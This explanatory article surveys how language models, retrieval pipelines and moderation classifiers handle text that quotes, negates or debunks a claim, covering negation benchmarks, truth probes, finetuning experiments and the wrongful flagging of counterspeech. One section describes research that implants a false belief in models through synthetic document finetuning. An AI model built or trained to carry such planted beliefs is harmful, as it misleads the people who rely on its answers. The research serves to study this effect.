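# How language models and search systems handle text that quotes, denies or debunks a claim

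## Stating a claim and mentioning it

The use–mention distinction is the difference between using words to say something and repeating them to talk about the words themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) illustrates it with a name. In "Jim went to Paris", the speaker uses the name to talk about a man. In "'Jim' has three letters", the speaker mentions the name to talk about the word.

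Philosophers have long warned students against confusing stating a claim with mentioning it. The distinction now matters in computing too, because people often repeat claims they do not accept. Fact-checkers restate rumours to refute them, and court reporters quote defendants. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of such text and process more of it when they answer questions, and search engines have to rank it. A system that treats a repeated claim as the writer's own can pass on a claim that the writer set out to correct.

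The textbook examples of use and mention concern single words. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to whole claims in online arguments. Someone who posts that the Covid vaccine is "an experimental gene therapy" uses the phrase. Someone who replies that this description is inaccurate has to repeat it, and so mentions it. In this wider sense, using a claim means asserting it as one's own, and mentioning it means repeating it to quote, report, deny or discuss it. A person who denies a claim without quoting it has not made the claim, even though in the strict philosophical sense they use its words rather than mention them.

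### One claim in six texts

Cakes normally bake at 350°F. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained language models to accept false facts, including that cakes should bake at 450°F, and later researchers have reused this example. According to *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026), the training documents claimed that professional bakers recommend the higher temperature because it produces a dark crust and a rapid rise. The error is a single number, so it is easy to follow from text to text. In the table, italics mark the words that all six texts share, and bold marks the words that change what a reader should conclude.

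| Form | Text | What a reader should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | *Cakes are normally baked at 450°F*, which gives them a dark crust and a rapid rise. | The writer holds that 450°F is normal. |
| Sentence negation | *Cakes are* **not** *normally baked at 450°F*. | The writer holds that 450°F is not normal. |
| Attributed quotation | **"***Cakes are normally baked at 450°F***," the owner of the bakery told a reporter.** | The owner said so. The reporter takes no side. |
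| Debunking article | **A tip on baking forums holds that** *cakes are normally baked at 450°F*. **Its supporters** promise a dark crust. (Several paragraphs on the tip's origin follow.) **Verdict: false. The usual setting is 350°F.** | The tip exists, and it is wrong. |
| Passage under a falsity label | **Notice: the passage below is false.** *Cakes are normally baked at 450°F*, which gives them a dark crust and a rapid rise. | The passage is wrong. |
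| Fiction | **The dragon tied on an apron.** *Cakes are normally baked at 450°F*, and **the king** wanted this one by noon. | Nothing about real cakes. |

Every row contains the six words of the claim in the same order. Only the sentence negation, which denies the claim within the sentence that carries it, separates them, by inserting a single word. The overlap is less exact in real arguments. Gligorić and colleagues compared 1,826 hateful or misleading statements with replies that people had written against them, and the longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.44 words. That is still enough to make the reply look much like the statement it opposes when the two are compared phrase by phrase.

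Words outside the shared text distinguish the rows, and their distance from the claim varies. "Not" is in the middle of the claim, the notice in the fifth row comes one sentence before it, and the verdict in a real debunking article may come several hundred words after it. Such notices and verdicts are falsity labels, meaning words outside the claim's own sentence that mark it as false. The debunking article and the labelled passage both carry one, but they present the claim differently. The article's author attributes it to other people from the start ("holds that", "its supporters"), so even a reader who stops early has some warning. The text below the notice repeats the first row word for word, so only the notice distinguishes the fifth row from the first.

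Neither the quotation nor the story includes a judgement on whether the claim is true. Mentioning a claim does not imply that it is false. If the bakery owner had told the reporter 350°F, the report would have mentioned a true claim in the same way. Gligorić and colleagues similarly separate the distinction between stating and mentioning a claim from the questions of whether a statement is factual and whether the speaker believes it. A person can also assert something false, or assert something without believing it.

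A writer can also deny a claim without the word "not". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) sorts negation by how it is expressed. Besides "no" and "not", it lists exclusions, prefixes and suffixes, verbs with negative meanings such as "deny" and "reject", and pairs of opposites. A baker could use any of these to deny the cake claim. The baker could write that everything in the shop except the cakes goes in at 450°F, that 450°F is unsuitable for cakes, or that good bakers reject that temperature for cakes. "Cakes need a hot oven" and "cakes need a cool oven" use a pair of opposites, and since neither sentence looks negative alone, a reader has to compare them to notice the conflict.

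### How a reader knows that a claim is asserted

The philosopher Peter Geach argued in *Assertion* (1965) that ordinary language has no word or sign that always accompanies a claim when its writer means it. He started from the idea, which he credits to the logician Gottlob Frege, that a proposition can be asserted in one place and not in another without any change in its content.

The argument uses a simple inference: if cakes are normally baked at 450°F, then bakeries need strong ovens; cakes are normally baked at 450°F; therefore bakeries need strong ovens. The clause about cakes appears in both premises, but the speaker asserts it only in the second. The inference is valid only if the clause means the same thing both times, so assertion cannot be part of its meaning. Adding "it is true that" does not make the clause an assertion, because that phrase can also follow "if". Frege had to invent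 a special symbol for assertion in his logic.

Geach likewise holds that to reject a claim is to assert its negation, so he sees no need for a separate act of rejecting. The second row of the table is therefore an assertion, like the first, but with different content. It contains the 450°F claim without asserting it.

A few expressions show whether the writer endorses a reported claim. "The owner *maintained* that cakes are normally baked at 450°F" commits the writer only to a report about the owner. With "*pointed out*", the writer also endorses the claim, and with "is *under the illusion*", the writer denies it. Otherwise, Geach finds only a negative clue in written language. Readers presume that the author of a nonfictional work asserts a sentence if it stands by itself between full stops and grammatically can be an assertion. This presumption can fail, as it does in the dragon's kitchen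 example and when a person recites a line of verse for its sound, a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on assertion.

Quotation marks do not always show whether a writer is stating a claim or mentioning it. Italics or indentation can replace them, speech has no clear equivalent, and Gligorić and colleagues note that people writing informally online often leave them out. The same words can also be both used and mentioned, which is common in newspapers. In "the owner said that cakes need 'a properly fierce oven'", the quoted phrase helps to report the owner's claim and also records the owner's wording. Readers rely mostly on context, so anything that removes the context or weakens its effect can change what the text appears to claim.

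### Two routes from a text to an answer

Text can influence a model's answer through training or through retrieval.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. They compare training to a guessing game. The model guesses the next token of a real text, and a number called the loss measures how far off the guess was. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside its neural network, to make the correct token more likely. Over billions of tokens, largely from the web, the model learns grammar and many facts.

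Suppose the training text is the assertion in the first row, and the model has reached "Cakes are normally baked at". A model already trained on many recipes will probably predict 350. The text continues with 450, so the adjustment makes 450 somewhat more likely after those words. The debunking article contains the same words followed by 450, so training on it also makes 450 more likely. The verdict comes later, as more tokens to predict, and training adjusts the model for those too. Training has no separate step that checks whether the author endorses the sentence.

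When a notice precedes the passage, the model can use the notice when it predicts 450. It could in principle learn that 450 follows those words only below such a notice, or it could learn a looser association between cakes and 450. Next-token training alone does not guarantee either outcome.

Developers can also finetune a finished model, which means training it further on texts they choose. Slocum and colleagues implanted the cake claim by synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which uses many machine-written documents designed to present one claim as true. Their pipeline produced imitation news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and they trained on 40,000 such documents per claim, together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Debunking articles would also repeat 450, but with a rejection nearby.

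Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, gives a model new information without changing its weights. The system looks up documents and passes them to the model along with the question. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim et al., 2026) divides the process into two phases. In the first, before anyone asks a question, the system splits its documents into short pieces called chunks and stores them in an index. Jurafsky and Martin mention chunks of about 100 tokens, roughly a short paragraph.

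The second phase begins with the user's question. A search component, the retriever, scores the stored chunks against the question, either by shared words or by vector similarity, which compares lists of numbers that represent meaning. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each of the top results and reorders them. The system then places the best few chunks in the prompt with an instruction to answer from them, and the model writes its answer, sometimes with a citation. An agent, a model that can call other programs, may request several searches in a row. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harness" for the code that runs these searches and assembles each new prompt.

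In-context reading is what the model does with text in its prompt. It depends on the earlier training but does not alter it. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the model loses whatever it picked up from the prompt when the conversation ends.

Chunking can erase differences among the six texts. A debunking article of 600 words makes perhaps eight chunks of 100 tokens. The opening, which contains the claim about 450°F, and the closing verdict become separate entries in the index, so the retriever may return the opening alone. If the text in the fifth row is split just below its notice, the chunk that reaches the prompt is identical to the text in the first row. Geach's presumption then misleads even a careful reader, because the chunk is a declarative sentence from a nonfictional source with nothing around it to cancel the assertion.

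### Three separate failures

Misreading a denial is a failure of in-context reading. The model has the relevant words in its prompt but draws the wrong conclusion from them, perhaps because it overlooks "not" or attributes the rumour to the person refuting it. Given the whole debunking article and asked what its author recommends, such a model would answer 450°F, the figure the article rejects. Gligorić and colleagues are concerned with automated moderation, where a filter that mistakes mentioning a claim for stating it removes the correction as if it were the misinformation.

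Learning the denied claim is a failure of training. The model trains on text that rejects the claim and later answers as if the claim were true, with no article in the prompt to misread. Researchers often say that such a model "believes" the claim. They use the word to describe how the model answers and acts, without assuming anything about inner experience. One test is to ask directly about oven settings, but the model might answer by merely repeating a phrase. Slocum and colleagues therefore also set tasks in which the temperature matters only indirectly, such as writing the code for a smart oven.

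A search system, or an answer built on its results, fails when it treats a denial as support for the claim being denied. For example, a user reads that cakes bake at 450°F, follows the citation and finds an article debunking the claim. The system is often right to retrieve that article, since a person who asks whether 450°F is correct needs it more than any other page, but the article shouldn't be counted as evidence for the claim. Negation in the query can also cause errors. Petcu and colleagues observe that it can completely reverse the relevance of a document that otherwise matches, so a search for cakes that do *not* bake at 450°F should return different pages from the same search without "not".

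These failures can produce the same answer. A system that answers 450°F and cites the debunking article may have retrieved only the article's opening chunk. Alternatively, the model may have received the whole article and missed the verdict, or its weights may have already favoured 450 strongly enough to override the article. To find the cause, an investigator can inspect the chunks that reached the prompt, then supply the complete article and ask what its author concludes, and finally ask the original question without any documents. If the model answers 450°F without documents, the investigator still needs its answer from before it trained on the article, because it may have learned the number elsewhere.

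## How models read negated sentences

### From filling blanks to CondaQA

Early language models often behaved as if words like "not" were missing from a sentence. BERT, which Google published in 2018, was trained to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Allyson Ettinger showed in 2020 that BERT disregarded negation in this task, according to *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026). Such a model can complete both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird".

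*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises a 2023 study of GPT-neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT in which larger models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Only instruction finetuning, which trains a model on example requests and answers, lessened this pattern.

Filling a blank is a narrow test, since "A robin is not a" has many correct endings. *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) tests whether models can draw conclusions from negated statements in Wikipedia passages. Crowdworkers wrote three new versions of each passage, one that paraphrased the negated statement, one that changed what the negation applied to, and one that removed the negation. In one passage, aptitude tests determine that a man is illiterate, while a rewritten version keeps the word "illiterate" but has the tests refute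 the assumption that he is. The workers also wrote questions about what the negated statement implied and answered them for every version, which produced 14,182 questions.

CondaQA has four versions of each passage, so it can measure consistency, which is stricter than accuracy. A model is consistent on a question only if it answers correctly for the original passage and all three rewrites. For 77.7% of the questions, removing the negation changed the correct answer, so a model that overlooks negation will usually fail this test. The best model, UnifiedQA-v2-3B, was trained on CondaQA's training questions. It answered 73% of the test questions correctly and was consistent on 42%, compared with 91% and 81% for people. BERT's larger version was consistent on 2.2%.

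### How current models do

Leading models now make few mistakes on a single plain "not". For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 short logic problems and reworded each in four ways. One rewording turns "Is the ground wet?" into "Is the ground not wet?", so the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no". In April 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini answered both versions correctly for 92 to 99% of the problems.

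Stacked negations caused more trouble. On problems that add two or three negations to a claim such as "cats are mammals", GPT-5.4 got every wording right only half the time, but 94% of the time with its reasoning effort set to high. The same setting made it do worse on problems about "all" and "some", where it wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions.

In ordinary logic, "not" means a claim is false, but in many databases it means only that nothing on record supports the claim. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) told models which of four formal readings of "not" to apply to a set of rules. Two frontier models scored 100% on the main test. The strongest open-source model scored between 59% and 74%, depending on the reading, and the weakest scored between 31% and 67%.

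*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), a study of ethical judgements, also found a wide gap between open and commercial models. When the statement was "They should NOT rob the store", open-source models disagreed about 80% of the time, which amounts to endorsing the robbery. But the same models endorsed the action only 29% of the time when the statement said "should", so they apparently rejected most statements either way. A general tendency to disagree would produce much the same numbers as a failure to read "not".

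Commercial models also often get negated factual questions wrong. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 105,048 pairs of questions for *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" Any city other than Madrid is a correct answer to the second question. When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 37 to 71% of the time. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

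The negated questions are odd, and the screening checked only that they were grammatical and clear. Some models may have treated "not" as a mistake and answered as if it weren't there. That probably isn't the whole explanation. Each model tended to have a default answer to negated questions, such as "Paris" for capitals, and it repeated the original answer far more often when that was also its default. Correcting a mistake in the question would not produce this pattern.

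The benchmarks also use different tasks. Gu and Chen's models only had to choose among "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined", whereas Yoon and colleagues' models had to reject one answer and supply another. The first task is more relevant to reading corrections and fact-checks, and strong models do it well as long as the negation is simple.

### Registering "not" without acting on it

Negation may affect a model's internal processing even when the model answers a negated question wrongly. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open models pairs of prompts that differed only in the negation, such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". For each pair, they compared the scores each model gave two possible next words, one correct for each prompt.

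Accuracy is the share of negated prompts in which the correct word gets the higher score. Sensitivity is the share of prompt pairs in which adding the negation moves the scores in the right direction, however slightly. If "bird" leads the alternative by five points in the original prompt and by one point in the negated prompt, the model is sensitive to the negation but still wrongly answers "bird". The six models scored 45 to 58% on accuracy, close to chance, and 95 to 98% on sensitivity.

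A language model processes its prompt in a series of layers, and attention is the part of each layer that carries information from earlier words to later ones. Zhou and colleagues traced the errors on negated prompts to attention in the later layers, which raised the probability of words that commonly appear with the negated concept. When they blocked attention from a chosen layer onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. They report results for the best layer in each model, so the gains are somewhat inflated, and about a third of the answers were still wrong.

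Yoon and colleagues found a similar contest in Gemma 3 12B, but they attribute failures to a weak correction. When the model succeeded, one attention component cut its attention to the words that lead to the original answer, such as "Spain", from 36% to 9%, compared with a cut from 38% to 17% when it failed. The model also repeated the original answer more often when it was more confident of it. They then finetuned the model to make larger corrections where its confidence was higher, which raised the share of changed answers from 58% to 97% on questions from the same source and from 47% to 85% on five other benchmarks.

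In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) argue that "not" should work as an operation, so that if a claim has probability *p*, its negation has probability 1 − *p*. A language model instead handles "not" as one more token. It spreads its probability over all possible strings of words, so a sentence and its negation share the total with every other string and cannot add up to 1. They conclude that logical errors are unavoidable in such a model.

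The proof depends on treating the probability of a string as a degree of belief in what the string expresses. But a long or clumsy sentence can be improbable as text even if it is certainly true. One way to avoid this problem is to ask the model whether a statement is true and compare the probabilities of the words "True" and "False".

### Comparing what a model encodes with what it answers

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used that method to ask whether models that misjudge negated statements lack the necessary information or fail to use it. The study compared six open-weight base models (4 to 12 billion parameters) with their post-trained versions. A base model has learned mainly by predicting text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually beginning with supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

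Laubrock tested the model on 748 pairs of negated statements about geography. A typical pair contains the true statement "The city of Bokaro is not in China" and the false statement that Bokaro is not in India. Laubrock asked the model whether each statement was true or false and measured how strongly it preferred "True" to "False" as the next word, averaging over both orders of the two options.

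Besides studying the answers, Laubrock trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict whether a statement is true from a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt. The probes used the activations at the last position of the prompt, two thirds of the way up the network. Laubrock tested each probe on statements not used to train it.

Both the probes and the answers received a score called d′ ("d-prime"), which comes from psychological research on how well people detect faint signals. Its starting point is the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher "true" score than a randomly chosen false one. The formula is

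d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means chance, and a negative d′ means that false statements tend to look truer than true ones. A perfect AUC would give an infinite d′, so Laubrock capped it, and with 748 pairs the cap is 4.54.

The d′ measure suits models that favour one answer. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to almost everything, so their accuracy would be near 50% whether or not their scores separated true statements from false ones. Because d′ depends on the order of the scores and not on where "True" overtakes "False", it can still detect that separation.

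| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after supervised finetuning | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06* | – | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97* | – | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

*\* These base models gave the words "True" and "False" little of their probability. A dash means that the developer released no version from that stage.*

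The probes reached the cap in every base model, but the models' answers varied widely. OLMo 2's d′ of 0.80 means it ranked a true statement above a false one about 71% of the time. Apertus did so only about 27% of the time, so it usually ranked the false statement higher. Both models judged the same kind of statement almost perfectly without the "not", so ignorance of geography cannot explain the errors. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged the negated statements perfectly. Laubrock suggests their original training text included material resembling instructions.

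The perfect probe scores show that the relevant geographical information reached the position where the model forms its answer. Laubrock also concludes from them that the models had combined the fact with the negation and then failed to use the result, but the scores alone don't establish this. Every statement in this set contains "not", so a statement is true exactly when its city and country do not belong together. A probe trained only on such statements can learn that a mismatch means "true" without detecting anything about negation.

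### Truth probes under negation

A better test is to train the probe on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and apply it unchanged to negated ones. When Laubrock did this with the base models, the probe tended to get the negated statements backwards, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. It tended to rate "Bokaro is not in India" as true because it was largely detecting whether the city and country matched. On plain statements, this had looked like detecting truth. The base models' answers may have followed the same signal, but Laubrock did not test this statement by statement.

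*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) helps to separate the two possibilities by comparing two directions in a model's activations. The first, A, is the average activation for true plain statements minus the average for false ones. The second, N, is the same difference for negated statements. The sum A + N points along a general truth direction, and the difference A − N points along one that depends on whether the statement contains a negation. If a model encoded only whether city and country match, N would be the exact opposite of A and the sum would be zero. If it encoded only truth, A and N would be identical and the difference would be zero.

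Results also depend on which layer the researcher probes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain facts classified such facts almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. Between layers 4 and 10 they classified almost every negated statement incorrectly, and in the middle layers they began to work on both kinds. One would expect this if the model first encodes which things belong together and incorporates "not" only later.

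*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes an earlier claim that truth probes generally fail under negation. It proposes that success depends more on the language model than on the design of the probe. Laubrock's results fit that idea. After supervised finetuning, the same kind of probe gave the correct sign on negated statements in both models tested, but d′ was 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 3.05 in Apertus.

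If a probe used to find out what a model believes is trained only on examples without negation, it may indicate that the model accepts a claim when the input text denies it. Testing the probe on negated statements with known answers would reveal this fault.

### Where finetuning repaired the answers

Supervised finetuning raised the d′ of OLMo 2's answers from 0.80 to 3.36 and that of Apertus's answers from −0.88 to the cap. To find out which layers were responsible, Laubrock first used model stitching, which combines the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of another. The base and finetuned layers fit together because the two models have the same architecture and finetuning started from the base model's weights. Laubrock measured d′ from the hybrid's answers. Moving the point where the two sets of layers join shows how many layers must be swapped to produce or remove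 the improvement.

Both models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, have 32 layers, and the tests used 300 pairs. Hybrids with 8 base layers at the bottom and finetuned layers above judged negated statements as well as the finetuned models did. With 16 base layers at the bottom, the improvement from finetuning disappeared (d′ of 0.38 in OLMo 2 and −0.94 in Apertus). In Apertus, placing 8 finetuned layers under base layers produced part of the improvement, and placing 12 produced all of it. The important changes were therefore mostly in layers 9 to 16, well below the point where the network outputs its next word.

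Activation patching can show which words of the prompt matter, unlike stitching, which replaces whole layers. Laubrock ran the finetuned model on a prompt and saved its activations after a given layer, then ran the base model on the same prompt up to that layer. Laubrock replaced the base model's activations at selected words with the saved ones, let the model finish and measured the answer. If replacing only the activations at the statement corrects the answer, then the finetuned model's activations there contain what is needed to correct it at that layer. The swap can also be done in reverse, by placing base activations in the finetuned model.

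At layer 16, the activations that mattered most were those at the instruction to answer with one word, which followed the statement and ended in "Answer:". Replacing these activations with the finetuned model's raised OLMo 2's score from 0.63 to 3.26 and Apertus's from −0.87 to 4.15, the maximum for 300 pairs. Replacing the activations at the statement itself had no effect in Apertus and helped only partly in OLMo 2.

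The two models differed in lower layers. At layer 12 of OLMo 2, the activations at the statement alone transferred 82% of the repair, even though every layer above still belonged to the base model. By layer 20 they transferred none. In Apertus, the activations at the statement never transferred more than 23%, while those after it transferred 96% at layer 10. Finetuning seems to have changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement, and mainly how Apertus uses the statement's content when processing later words. The same difference appeared when Laubrock put the statement before the question, so OLMo 2's encoding changed even when the model had not yet processed the question.

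The two Gemma models fell in between. In both, from about the middle of the network upward, the activations of the words after the statement produced the whole repair. Below that, the statement's own activations transferred at most 19% of the repair in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. At layer 16 of the larger model's 48, the words *before* the statement transferred 90%. A patch shows where a difference is located at one layer, but the computation that produced it may have happened in a lower layer. Stitching is equivalent to patching every word at once, so its agreement with patching is not independent confirmation.

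The finetuning data may explain the repair. OLMo 2's data included 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true or false, and Laubrock estimates about 2,300 for Apertus, but this is only a correlation. Laubrock tested the general idea with a different judgement, whether a person or an AI had written a text. Adding about 2,000 correctly labelled examples to a small finetuning run raised OLMo 2's d′ on newspaper texts from around zero to 2.18. A few thousand examples can therefore change how a model answers this kind of question, but the experiment did not involve negation.

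The geography statements are also very simple denials, each with one "not", one city and one country. A debunking article may deny a claim indirectly or several paragraphs after stating it. All six models are small by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently. The Gemma base models gave "True" and "False" a combined probability of only 18 to 32%, which makes the order of the two scores less reliable. Post-training does not always improve results either, since OLMo 3 fell from a perfect score to 3.80.

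### Reading a denial and learning from one

Laubrock's study and Gu and Chen's both measure in-context reading. Laubrock's finetuning changed the models' weights and improved their judgement of negated statements in the prompt. It was not meant to teach them where Bokaro is; the base models already had that information. Gu and Chen's questions also stay in the prompt while the model answers.

Neither study shows what a model learns when it trains on a denial. A model could correctly judge "Cakes are not normally baked at 450°F" when the sentence is in its prompt, yet become more likely to give 450°F as the baking temperature after training on that sentence.

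## Telling quotation and rebuttal from endorsement

Many rebuttals don't contain the word "not", so a model has to infer from the surrounding text who is making the claim (attribution) and whether the writer agrees with it (stance).

Most of the evidence comes from content moderation, where software searches posts for hate speech and misinformation. Some of these posts are counterspeech, which *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) describes as non-aggressive replies that offer facts or other viewpoints, or try to calm the argument.

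### Cues in a rebuttal

One post in Gligorić and colleagues' data reports that South Africa's chief justice called Covid vaccines satanic and a plot to alter people's DNA. A reply begins, "'The plot to alter DNA' is wrong." It then cites the CDC, the US public health agency, to show that the vaccine uses mRNA and doesn't interact with DNA, and complains that someone has misquoted the judge.

The quotation marks show that the phrase is someone else's, and "wrong" gives the writer's stance. "Misquoted" is a reporting verb, which shows that the reply is about what somebody said. But the reply also includes "As mentioned by CDC", which introduces the correction, not the rumour. Counting cues is therefore not enough, because a reader has to match each cue to the right statement.

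A classifier that looks only for suspicious words would miss the difference between endorsing a claim and rebutting it. Suppose it adds 2 points for each "DNA" and 1 each for "vaccine" and "plot", and subtracts 1 for "wrong". The bare claim "the vaccine is a plot to alter DNA" scores 4. A reply that quotes the claim, calls it wrong and mentions DNA again in its explanation scores 5, so explaining the error more thoroughly can make a reply look more suspicious.

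Real moderation systems are more complex, but some have a similar weakness. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial services in 2024. The services often relied on the names of groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech, and they flagged too much counterspeech. In one set of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385.

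### The 2024 test

Gligorić and colleagues ran what appears to be the first direct test of whether language models can tell use from mention in online arguments. They took pairs of statements and replies from existing collections. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech, while social media users and people recruited for the task wrote the replies to Covid misinformation. Two annotators checked a sample of 160 texts and confirmed that the original statements used the harmful language and the replies mentioned it.

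Three OpenAI models, all long since superseded, read each text and answered with a single letter, A for use or B for mention, so they could not reason in writing. In a separate test, the same models judged whether each text was hateful or misinformation.

| Topic and model | Replies classed as use | Harmful statements classed as mention | Replies flagged as harmful | Harmful statements not flagged |
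|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, GPT-3.5 Instruct | 18% | 15% | 26% | 13% |
| Hate speech, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7% | 20% | 11% | 22% |
| Hate speech, GPT-4 | 20% | 4% | 9% | 20% |
| Misinformation, GPT-3.5 Instruct | 34% | 40% | 26% | 19% |
| Misinformation, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8% | 50% | 22% | 14% |
| Misinformation, GPT-4 | 23% | 4% | 10% | 8% |

GPT-4 had the lowest average error on both tasks, but it classed about a fifth of the replies as "use". GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on replies only because it tended to answer "mention", which it also did for half the misinformation. The hate-speech figures are rough, with a margin of error of nearly nine percentage points either way on GPT-4's 20%.

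The test also included older classifiers built for moderation. One, a version of RoBERTa trained to detect fake news, flagged nearly everything, including 95% of the misinformation and 98% of the replies to it.

Mistaking mention for use may cause wrongful flags. GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the replies it had wrongly classed as use, but only 4.5% of those it had correctly classed as mention. Even so, it usually did not flag the replies it had misclassified. Some replies may also be harder to read, which could cause both mistakes. The link was clear only for misinformation. For hate speech, the rates were 12.5% and 6.9%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

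The rate of false flags also depended on which group a reply defended. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of replies defending Jewish people and about 1% of those defending women. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a similar pattern, and it also flagged 98% of the hateful statements about Jewish people but only 54% of those about migrants. It seems to have been more likely to flag text about some groups, whichever side the writer took.

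Quotation marks may have made GPT-4 more likely to flag replies to misinformation. It flagged 25% of replies with quotation marks and 10% of those without. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people tend to use quotation marks when they repeat harsher language.

The paper also reports that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes when replies contained forceful words such as "lies" and "fake". That result is harder to rely on because the paper's formula and discussion define the flagged and unflagged groups in opposite ways.

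### Explaining the distinction in the prompt

Gligorić and colleagues then tried to reduce the wrongful flags by changing the moderation prompt. In one version, they explained that repeating hateful or false language to debunk it does not make a text hateful or false. In another, they gave correctly labeled examples of harmful statements and rebuttals. In a third, they combined both and had the model reason step by step about use and mention before deciding. The table shows how often GPT-4 still flagged a reply.

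| Prompt | Replies to hate speech flagged | Replies to misinformation flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| With explanation | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| With examples | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| With both, and step-by-step reasoning | 1.6% | 4.2% |

With the combined prompt, the share of hateful statements GPT-4 caught fell only slightly, from 80% to 78%, and the share of misinformation fell from 92% to 90%. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a similar improvement but caught 27% less misinformation than before.

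The examples in the hate-speech prompt closely resemble the test cases. Each rebuttal repeats a bigoted statement and openly condemns it, so the gains may be smaller for replies that disagree more subtly. The prompt also states a moderation rule that allows debunking, so some of the improvement may come from that rule rather than from better interpretation of the replies.

Adding definitions to a prompt has had mixed results elsewhere. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) varied the definition of hate speech given to three small open models and found no consistent effect across them.

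Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, studied reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. Giving models definitions of reclaimed and hostile use brought GPT-4o and Gemma 2 closer to the judgement of community members, but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, improved most when its policy stated that reclaimed language was allowed. But the change lowered its estimated likelihood of a violation for hostile posts as well as friendly ones, so it flagged less without getting better at telling them apart.

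### How newer models do

Newer models classify most short test sentences correctly, but some still flag rebuttals. In September 2026, Wang and Song (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 2026) tested four models from Chinese developers on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short texts that researchers wrote to expose particular weaknesses in hate-speech detectors. Each model's score, the average of its accuracy on hateful texts and its accuracy on harmless texts, was between 95% and 97%.

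One of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, flagged 27 of the 173 texts that quote hate speech to challenge it, or about 16%. These texts make up less than 5% of HateCheck, so the errors barely affect the overall score. The model did detect the quotation in at least one case, where its explanation was that the text repeated a derogatory phrase "even though it is presented as a quotation". Such explanations may not show how a model reached its answer. But the prompt gave no instructions on how to treat quotations, which suggests that the model applied its own rule against repeating abuse. If so, an instruction about quotations might help more than a model that is better at recognizing them.

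Hate speech is harder to filter on ordinary social media than in a test set because it is rare there. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had people label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022 and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, a filter that catches 95% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, close to the scores on HateCheck, would flag about 276 hateful tweets and nearly 5,000 harmless ones out of every 100,000, so only about one flag in 19 would be correct.

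Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 could catch most hateful tweets only by flagging many harmless ones. When they looked more closely at the mistakes of older, specialised classifiers, the most common false alarms were tweets that were rude but not hateful. Tweets that quoted or mentioned hate were among the main remaining causes. The GPT-5.1 prompt included a detailed definition of hate speech but no instruction about quotations, so the test does not show whether the 2024 remedy would have helped. The researchers recommend using such systems to choose which tweets human moderators should review first.

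### Keeping track of who said what

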